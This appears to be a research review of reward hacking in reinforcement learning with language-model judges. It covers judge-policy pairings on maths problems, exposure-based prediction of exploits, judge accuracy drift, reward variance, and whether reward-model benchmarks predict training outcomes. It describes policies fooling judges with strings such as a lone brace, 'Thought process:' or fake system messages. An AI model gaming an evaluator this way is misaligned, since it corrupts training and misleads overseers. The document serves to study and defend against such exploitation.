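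### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Wang built such a design from small open-weight models. The two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four judges trained both policies and four trained only one, giving 12 pairings. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps, for a total of 42 runs. Four control runs used the true answers as the reward.

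The judges started out with very different error rates, so the raw rates are hard to compare. For each pairing, Wang set the threshold for acceptance at the score that let through 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. At that threshold, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of its wrong answers. The fooled fraction h allows for these differences:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

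FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is its rate before training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 0.218 of the larger policy's wrong answers before training and about 0.54 late in training. Its rate rose by about 0.322 out of a possible 0.782, so h is about 0.41. With the same policy, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate went from 0.555 to 0.98. That increase is only somewhat larger, but the largest possible increase was 0.445, so h is above 0.95.

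In the table, depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, and onset is the step at which h reached 0.3 and stayed there for a second measurement. The gap is the judge's lead over the policy in log-odds, calculated here from the published figures.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Gap | Onset (step) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
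| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49.4 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 12.9 | 0.99 |
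| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17.2 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.98 |

Policies tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between depth and AUC is −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that policies always fooled the more accurate judge less deeply. The correlation between depth and the gap is only −0.30, and its interval includes zero. For onset, the correlations are 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

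Within each family, policies fooled the larger judge less deeply. With the smaller policy, depth fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew. It fell from 0.83 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.99 to 0.85 for OLMo-2, although the interval for the OLMo-2 difference just touches zero. The larger Llama and OLMo-2 judges also came from different releases than the smaller ones, so size was not the only change.

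Judge size is much less predictive across model families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge levelled off at 0.37, the Llama judge at 0.67 and the OLMo-2 judge at 0.85. The OLMo-2 result was slightly worse than that of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. AUC doesn't fully explain these differences either. The 8-billion Llama judge and the 3-billion Qwen judge had nearly the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers (0.842 and 0.844), but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more (0.82 against 0.67).

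More accurate judges limited the damage to the policy. After 150 steps, the smaller policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2% under the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge and to 9% under the 1.5-billion Qwen judge, while it was still 33% under the 7-billion Qwen judge. But no judge produced a clear improvement. The largest average gain for any pairing at any evaluation was under 4 percentage points, and even the 7-billion Qwen judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

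Of 220 accepted answers marked wrong, 127 first went wrong in the plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation), 54 in the arithmetic, and 28 in reading the problem. Arithmetic slips made up about a quarter of the sample under each of the three Qwen2.5 judges, so weaker judges did not let through a noticeably larger share of them. The policies seem to have produced more of the plausible wrong solutions they were already writing, rather than learned to exploit a specific weakness in a weak judge.

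### Where the accounts predict opposite results

Before running most of the pairings, Wang chose two comparisons in which the less accurate judge has the larger gap. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge trains the 0.5-billion policy (a gap of 2.40), and the 7-billion judge trains the 1.5-billion policy (a gap of 1.49). The gap account predicts that the 3-billion judge will resist exploitation for at least as long as the 7-billion judge and be exploited no more severely by the end.

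It did worse on every measure. Its policy reached the 0.3 threshold 2.6 times sooner and the originally planned threshold of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, and the final depth was 0.40 higher. The order is the same in KL divergence as in steps. The smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats at onset, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 for the larger one, although this figure is available for only two of the larger policy's four runs.

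The other comparison is between the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy (gap 1.76) and the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy (gap 0.99). In the pair with the larger gap, the policy again exploited its judge sooner, by a factor of 1.6 at the lower threshold and 1.9 at the higher one, and the depth was 0.32 higher.

These results contradict the gap account, at least for judges as large as or larger than the policy. They support the judge account less strongly, because each comparison changes the policy as well as the judge. A policy that solves only a third of the problems has fewer correct answers for training to reinforce, which could also make it start exploiting the judge sooner. The comparisons were also meant to be descriptive, with no formal test, and Wang added the versions using KL, depth and the lower threshold after most of the results were in.

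### What twelve pairings can't separate

The correlations are only weak evidence for the judge account. AUC correlates more strongly than the gap with both depth and onset, but the differences are very uncertain, at −0.38 for depth (interval −0.95 to 0.00) and 0.36 for onset (interval 0.00 to 0.91). These intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the pairings were independent, when many share a judge or a policy.

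The gap account and the judge account are hard to tell apart, partly because of how the gap is defined. The gap is the log-odds of AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, and there are only two policies. The gap account therefore differs from the judge account only in moving all five of the larger policy's pairings down the scale by the same amount, about 1.16. Adding judges would help only a little, and a real test needs more policies.

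The question is therefore whether the larger policy exploits the same judge more. For three of the four judges used to train both policies, exploitation began later with the larger policy, and its depth was slightly or clearly lower. The exception was the 7-billion Qwen judge, where exploitation reached the 0.5 threshold about twice as fast with the larger policy. By Wang's written decision rule, the result was a policy effect under the strong judge only. He reasonably doesn't accept that verdict, because exploitation of this judge levels off just below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the two onsets are close, and correcting the marking script's errors makes the two depths practically equal.

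Perhaps the larger policy exploits judges less only because it can answer more problems correctly. To check, Wang looked at 324 problems that neither policy had solved in any sample before training. Late in training, the fooled fraction on these problems was 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger one under the 3-billion Qwen judge, and 0.37 and 0.34 under the 7-billion judge. Here too, the larger policy was no better at fooling the judges. But correct answers to other problems could still have influenced its training, so the check doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

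The unit of the gap is also debatable, because it subtracts skill at solving problems from skill at judging whether answers are right. Comparing how many problems each model solves would be more natural, but Wang recorded this for only two judges. It gives a different picture of which model is ahead. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge solved 60.5% of the problems, and the larger policy it was judging solved 61%.

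### A judge smaller than the policy

The gap account matters most where the judge is the weaker model, but only one of the 12 pairings has a judge smaller than the policy. For that pairing, Wang looked for a judge smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Qwen2.5-0.5B could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.581, and failed the entry test. Qwen3-0.6B passed with an AUC of 0.702, slightly above the 0.677 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge on the same policy.

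If size relative to the policy mattered, the policy should have exploited the smaller judge sooner or more deeply than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, it reached the 0.3 threshold at about the same time (step 18 against step 17) and the 0.5 threshold somewhat later, if anything (step 30 against step 21). Depth of exploitation couldn't settle the question, because it was already 0.965 with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, leaving almost no room for a higher value.

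This result doesn't support a gap effect, but it is only weak evidence against one. The small judge solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy, so it wasn't clearly weaker despite being smaller. It also belonged to a newer model family and used a different chat format. Wang wrote before the runs that this pairing couldn't distinguish between the accounts.

Neither accuracy nor lead over the policy easily explains the difference between the small Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The two had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, and therefore almost the same lead, yet the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge about 1.9 times sooner and 0.18 more deeply. Something else about the judges must matter, but this one comparison can't show whether it is size, family or format.

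### Choosing a predictor before seeing the results

If the judge matters most, some measure of it taken before training should predict how badly it will fail. Wang tried eight such measures on the first eight pairings, alongside three simpler ones that included AUC. The best predictor was a calibration slope, which describes how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

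With eight candidates and only eight pairings, at least one candidate was likely to look good by chance. Wang therefore fixed the choice and the fitted formula before running three judges not used in the selection, Llama 8B and the two OLMo-2 models. Predictions of their depths were off by an average of 0.188 using the slope and 0.095 using AUC. AUC ranked all three judges correctly, while the slope reversed one pair.

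AUC did better in this small test by putting the three judges in the right order, but a random measure would do that one time in six. Wang calls the test inconclusive. It does at least show that the 0.95, though high, was weak evidence, and it gives reason to treat the −0.69 correlation between AUC and depth cautiously too.

### How much weight the study can bear

All of this evidence comes only from grade-school word problems, with one judging prompt and one training recipe. The policies have at most 1.5 billion parameters and the judges at most 8 billion. The judges answer yes or no without reasoning first and were not trained to judge, so they are close to the weakest judges a developer might use. The ranking of the two accounts could change for the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues studied.

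According to the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang proposed the questions and hypotheses, designed each stage, read the sampled answers and checked the results, and he takes responsibility for the content. Plans written before each stage make it harder for either of them to pick a convenient analysis afterwards, and the paper lists where the work departed from those plans. But errors in code are easy to miss when the same system writes both the code and the account of what it did. An independent rerun would take little computing time, since the whole study took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors.

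### More capable policies against the same reward

The idea that more capable learners exploit a flawed reward more is older than language-model judges. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, diabetes treatment, and an Atari game. They wrote nine rewards that differed from the true goal, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

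In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Small agents let a car merge onto the motorway by slowing the others a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road so that it never merged. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but lengthened the average journey, because the stopped car never arrived.

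The flawed reward was the same for every agent, so the change must have come from the agent. That contradicts a strict judge account, in which the evaluator's errors alone determine the outcome. But the pattern didn't always hold. The true reward didn't fall in four of the nine cases, and in the Atari game larger agents flew better and scored more real points. The flawed reward was also a fixed formula with no skill of its own, so the experiment can't show whether a gap in skill between two models matters.

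Because the drops can be sudden, a later study with only two or three policy sizes may show no trend and miss a threshold just above its largest model, as Wang concedes about his own two sizes. Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their simulations, even where agents exploited the difference, so good average agreement did not prevent exploitation.

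Experiments with language models disagree about policy size when the judge is fixed:

| Study | Judge | Policies | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 12M and 3B reward models | 1.2B, 6B | Decline at about the same KL divergence |
| Wang | Four judges, 1.5B to 7B | 0.5B, 1.5B | Little change, or later onset |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | GPT-4o-mini | 7B, 14B, 32B | No visible change |
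| Raychev and colleagues | 4B, reasoning | 0.6B to 8B | Earlier decline from a higher peak |
| Raychev and colleagues | 4B, answer-only | 0.6B to 8B | Higher ratings |

The study with GPT-4o-mini covers the largest models and gives the clearest support for the view that the judge's own accuracy matters, rather than its lead over the policy. Using a policy more than four times as large made no visible difference, which fits only that view. Replacing the judge had a large effect. With the 7-billion-parameter policy and medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the reference panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% under gpt-oss-120b. This second result fits both views, because a better judge also has a bigger lead.

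The reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues is the main evidence on the other side, and they suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Yet the largest policy, which declined first, also reached the highest peak. If a shrinking lead made the judge less useful, we would expect the peak to be lower as well as earlier. A policy that learns faster would reach both the benefits and the exploits in fewer steps, which fits these runs better.

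The 8-billion-parameter policy wrote the highest-rated stories in the study when trained against the answer-only judge, which was half its size. Its rating peaked at 1,736 Elo points at step 450, near the end of the measurements. The ratings come from a reference judge that may share the answer-only judge's errors, so this result is stronger evidence that size ratios fail to predict ratings than that the stories were good.

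Differences in onset are also noisier than they appear from a single run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used programming tasks with deliberate loopholes in the automatic checks, and no language-model judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy ten times under each of eight recipes and recorded when half of its answers were cheating. When the ten runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' medians differed by 24% on average. The factor of 2.6 in Wang's planned comparison is well above that noise, but a difference of a few steps between two policies is too small to distinguish from it.

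The training recipe also affects when cheating takes over. Deng and colleagues found that cheating didn't always take over sooner in policies that cheated more before training, and that reordering the same tasks could nearly double the number of steps before it did. Neither account includes task order, though it can matter as much as many of the differences in judge or policy above.

They also built a simulator of how training spreads each kind of behaviour, and fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. Given only the larger policy's behaviour before training and the planned training recipe, the simulator predicted that policy's median onset to within about 11%. This suggests that the larger model's size mattered mainly because it changed what the model wrote at the start, rather than how training affected it. This interpretation is tentative because they tested only two model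 sizes and two loopholes.

Even a severe flaw in a judge can go unexploited if the policy starts out rarely writing the answers that trigger it. As a check on their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a box around the final result, right or wrong. A policy that they had taught to write such answers began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 of them had been accepted. A policy of the same size that had not been taught to do this wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge.

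### Judges that fall behind

A judge's accuracy depends on which policy's answers it is scoring, though both accounts treat it as fixed. In Wang's study, all four judges that trained both policies were slightly less accurate on the answers of the larger, more capable policy, before any training against them. AUC was lower by 0.063 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.036 for the 3-billion, 0.012 for the 7-billion, and 0.065 for the Llama judge. But the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of policy, since the judges' AUCs on the smaller policy's answers ranged from 0.740 to 0.885.

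Judges trained on one generation of models may lose more accuracy when they judge the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with difficult mathematics problems. They divided nine answering models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using three training methods for each. Each judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer by the same model.

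All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The 24-billion-parameter judge had both the smallest and the largest drop, depending on how it was trained, so its size did not reliably prevent a large drop.

Such a loss may occur because the judge's training data is out of date or because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining on the strong group's answers helps to distinguish these causes, because it can fix only the first. It improved accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained with DPO had lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0 from retraining, so outdated data could explain the whole loss. The same model trained by imitation had lost 4.1 points and regained only 0.3, so in that case the mistakes were probably harder to spot, or imitation was a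 poor way to learn to spot them.

The judge can therefore lose accuracy during training before any exploitation begins, just because the policy has become better at the task. Singh and colleagues didn't train policies against their judges, so the size of the effect under training is unknown. Their strong models also hadn't adapted to the judge, and a policy rewarded for every mistake the judge misses would probably lower the judge's accuracy further.

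The obvious response is to update the judge as the policy improves. With DPO, training the old judges further on newer answers cut their losses from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Judges trained from scratch on the strong group's answers also remained usable on the weak group's, scoring at most 3.3 points below judges trained on the weak group's answers. But when the questions were new to the judge too, accuracy was as much as 10.2 points lower than on questions from its training, and the 24-billion-parameter judge had the biggest drop.

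## Do good scores on judge tests predict resistance under training?

Developers usually call a judge strong because it does well on a fixed test. But training changes a policy's answers to get higher scores from the judge. The test result may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the judge evaluates those new answers.

### What a fixed test contains

*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, contains pairs of answers in which one is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later test that combines 16,038 human choices between answers by 20 popular chat models with questions that have known solutions. Neither test includes answers from a policy trained for several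 hundred steps against the judge being evaluated.

Such a sample may contain almost none of the answers that matter most. Lyu and colleagues searched an untrained policy's output and found that about one answer in 9,200 fooled the judge. A test of 1,000 answers from that policy would have only a 10% chance of including one. A judge that accepted every such answer would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. But a policy that wrote only such answers would be just 9 nats or so (the logarithm of 9,200) from its starting point, slightly less than the distance reached by the largest best-of-n selections of Gao and colleagues.

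### A maths judge that improved on the test and failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared test results with training results for judges that see the correct answer and only decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Simple matching rules marked every answer first. They almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° for π/4. The judge saw only the rejected answers and could overturn the rejections.

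For the test, GPT-4o labelled 8,000 answers from four collections of maths problems, and its labels agreed closely with people's (kappa of 0.93). The researchers fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B with several judges.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Both are measured on answers that the rules had not passed. The attack column gives the success rate of the most effective of six kinds of planted wrong answer. The policy's score is its best average over six maths benchmarks.

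| Judge added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Best attack | Policy's score | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 55.6 | Yes |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% | 57.0 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | – | No |

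After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell steeply. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Most of the answers that fooled the judge were a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish. The policy did better when trained with the rules alone, scoring 58.7 rather than 55.5 on another maths collection. On science questions, it started at 36.4 and rose to 41.4 with the rules alone, but fell to 35.9 with the judge.

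Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes judges more accurate but also more vulnerable. Their evidence that it makes them more vulnerable is weak, because only one fine-tuned judge failed. General-Verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for the same job, had the best test results, and the policies did not exploit it. So a good test score neither makes a judge exploitable nor guarantees that it will resist exploitation.

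Different prompts also confound the comparison between the failed judge and its original version. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, while the original's contained only the correct answer and the policy's answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that removing the question sharply reduced false positives, so the prompt may explain part of the difference between the judges.

The prompt may also explain why the two groups got such different results for Qwen2.5-72B. The model accepted more than half of the empty answers on every dataset in Zhao and colleagues' main test, but none of the six kinds of attack in Huang and colleagues' test fooled it more than 1.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for such models left out the question, let the judge reason, and included an instruction to reject nonsense. A test result applies to a judge with a particular prompt, so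 it is much less informative if the prompt changes before training.

The safest judge was xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without reasoning. During training, its average reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The researchers suggest that attacks have no reasoning to disrupt, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore style. The lack of reasoning can't fully explain the result, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave only verdicts when Zhao and colleagues found it easy to fool. xVerify-3B's training as a judge probably matters more.

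### Predicting the loophole before training

Attack tests seem a better guide than ordinary accuracy, but in the table they don't separate the judges cleanly either. The best attack fooled two judges more than a quarter of the time, yet neither was exploited in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the original DeepSeek model. Lyu and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that the policies may rarely have written the answers that fool this judge. They tested whether exposure, the number of such answers rewarded per step, could predict exploitation.

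To do so, they planted their 14 patterns in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so a pattern common in one version was rare in another. Before training, they submitted one typical string for each pattern to every judge on 471 problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each policy on hard problems and 4,000 on easy ones, and counted the patterns.

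The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three versions of the policy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. Exploitation began in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in the policy's output in 2.

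Over the 24 runs with the original four judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974. The false-positive rate alone reached 0.937 and frequency alone 0.847. The judge's ordinary accuracy reached only 0.379, which is worse than chance. That last figure needs some care, because a judge's accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns in a run and can therefore only rank the judges, of which there were four:

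| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Runs with exploitation, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |
| The fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |

Four judges are too few to show that accuracy is harmful, but a developer who chose among them by accuracy would have had little idea how well they would hold up under training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a different setting, in which the judge's task was to catch cheating. They also found that judges with similar accuracy before training diverged during it, and that the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy.

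The audit also shows why the attack rates of Huang and colleagues understated the weakness of their fine-tuned judge. Across many strings of empty symbols, that judge accepted an average of 29.5% and its original version 23.6%. For a single opening brace, Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 63% for the fine-tuned judge and 13% for the original. For some patterns, the acceptance rate for the typical string differed from the average by as much as 67 percentage points.

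How much frequency improves on the false-positive rate as a predictor depends partly on the doses that the researchers chose. They tested exposure, which combines the two measures, more directly in six further runs. Each run had only two planted patterns, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In one run, the judge accepted the words "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and a lone brace on 69%, but the policy wrote the brace nearly four times as often. The brace therefore had the higher exposure, and it took hold first, at step 40. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first.

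The brace led at first, but "Thought process:" passed the threshold at step 50 and had replaced it by the end of the run. Once one exploit appears in most of the policy's outputs, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. The judge's acceptance rate therefore has more influence than frequency on which exploit dominates in the end, though frequency helps determine which one takes hold first.

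Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. With x as the exposure before training, the fitted step is

$$t \approx 281\,/\,x^{1.03}$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. That is a finding about runs of 300 steps, not a safe level. If the formula held outside the range of the data, an exposure of 0.3 would lead to exploitation at around step 970, within the 1,200 steps that Liu and colleagues used.

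Batch size may explain why Huang and colleagues' policy found the brace without it being planted. At the natural rate of one in 9,200, training with 256 answers per step produces a judge-fooling answer about once every 36 steps. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per step, which at the same rate would produce nearly one every step. This is only a plausible explanation, because each answer has less weight in a larger batch and their policy was a different model.

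One failed prediction shows what exposure leaves out. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule and predicted which other pattern would take hold. They were right three times. The fourth time they expected a fake system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's usual answers, so the message brought hardly any advantage and never spread. A second score allows for this by subtracting the initial acceptance rate q from the pattern's false-positive rate:

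$$\text{score} = p\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here p is the pattern's frequency in the policy's output. This score reached an AUC of 0.993, although it was not one of the study's main tests. In the runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had previously taken hold first, another pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

The method can assess only patterns that someone has thought to list. The list did not include the invented rules and false endings that fooled the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues. The method also tells us little about judges that pass the audit. Lyu and colleagues left out a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, because it accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 1.5% of problems, so the study does not show what a policy trained against such a judge would eventually find.

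### Slow exploitation can mean slow learning

A judge may also resist exploitation for a long time because the policy learns very little from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that how fast training improves a policy depends on the judge's reward variance as well as its accuracy. Reward variance is how widely the judge's scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.499 has perfect accuracy, but the difference is so small that it provides almost no training signal.

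They prove a lower bound on the time t that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where V is the reward variance at the start and c depends on the policy and the size of the increase:

$$t \ge c\,V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus multiplies the minimum time by 10. The bound applies to gains in both the judge's score and true quality, so low variance delays exploitation and improvement together. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training against a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training against one that puts nearly every pair in the wrong order. The inaccurate judge only has to score one good answer much higher than everything else.

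The theory was tested by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model as the reference judge. Five other reward models were trained on the reference judge's labels, with the share of training pairs that came from the policy varying between them. A sixth kept the reference judge's ranking exactly but had scores that were closer together. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
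|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in the reference score correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the squeezed reward model, which Razin and colleagues built to make this point. They note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

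A more realistic example is the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers. A fixed test would have ranked it first among the five ordinary reward models, but it was the worst at judging the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Accuracy becomes more important later in training. With long enough training, the reference score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the reference judge itself, and under the learned models it could start to fall. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice for it.

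GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which undoes any uniform compression of the scores. But if a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero. A judge that always did this would never be exploited, but it would be useless for training. The step at which exploitation begins is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the policy's true quality had improved by then.

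The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy, so there may be no single ranking of judges. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest *RewardBench* score had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most during training, but it did not produce the largest rise in the reference score because it was too inaccurate.

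### Which benchmarks predict the trained model's quality?

Frick and colleagues have the best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results that people notice. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models blind. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best single predictor of the votes. Their benchmark as a whole had a correlation of 0.77 with the voting results, while *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with them.

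With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual formula. Frick and colleagues also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and with that many comparisons some measure will usually look good by chance. Wang's best predictor, for example, did worse than AUC on new judges. The negative result for *RewardBench* is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked reward models that already scored well on it, which leaves little variation for the scores to explain.

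The votes are also evidence about the effect of reward model size, and they avoid the problem of errors shared with a reference judge. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1,204, and the one trained with the 20-billion version scored 1,173. In the Athene family, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored slightly higher, at 1,216 compared with 1,209, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. The largest of the nine reward models, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, at 1,172, compared with 1,178 for the model before this training.

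These results show more about how well a reward model teaches a policy than about how well it resists exploitation. Each reward model chose between answers that the original model had written beforehand, so the policy had no chance to search for the reward model's errors as it learned. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain, which is plausible, but this training gave the policies little opportunity to do so.

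Studies of overoptimization itself give less support for relying on accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions judging reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of preferences. It found that reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under optimization, as Raychev and colleagues' reversed ranking of reasoning and answer-only judges would suggest. It also found that test design mattered, since for a fixed budget, adding answers per prompt was more effective than adding prompts.

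*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* supports the same change. Its test compares one correct solution with many wrong ones. Scores on this test correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while *RewardBench* scores correlated only weakly. Using many wrong answers might help because it magnifies small differences between judges. Suppose one judge ranks a correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time and another does so 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the first judge ranks the correct answer above all of nine wrong ones 39% of the time and the second 91%. Optimization favors the highest-scoring answer, so this test is also closer to how a judge is used in training.

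*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) advises benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal. Work by Razin and colleagues gives one good reason for this advice. If judges were ranked by how little overoptimization they allow, a judge from which the model learns nothing would rank first.

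Newer benchmarks check their scores against training results from the start. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote a harder test with new human prompts, on which reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original. They report that scores on the new test correlate highly with results from best-of-n and from PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks for the same two methods. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy wrongly treats every error as harmful, when different errors affect training differently.

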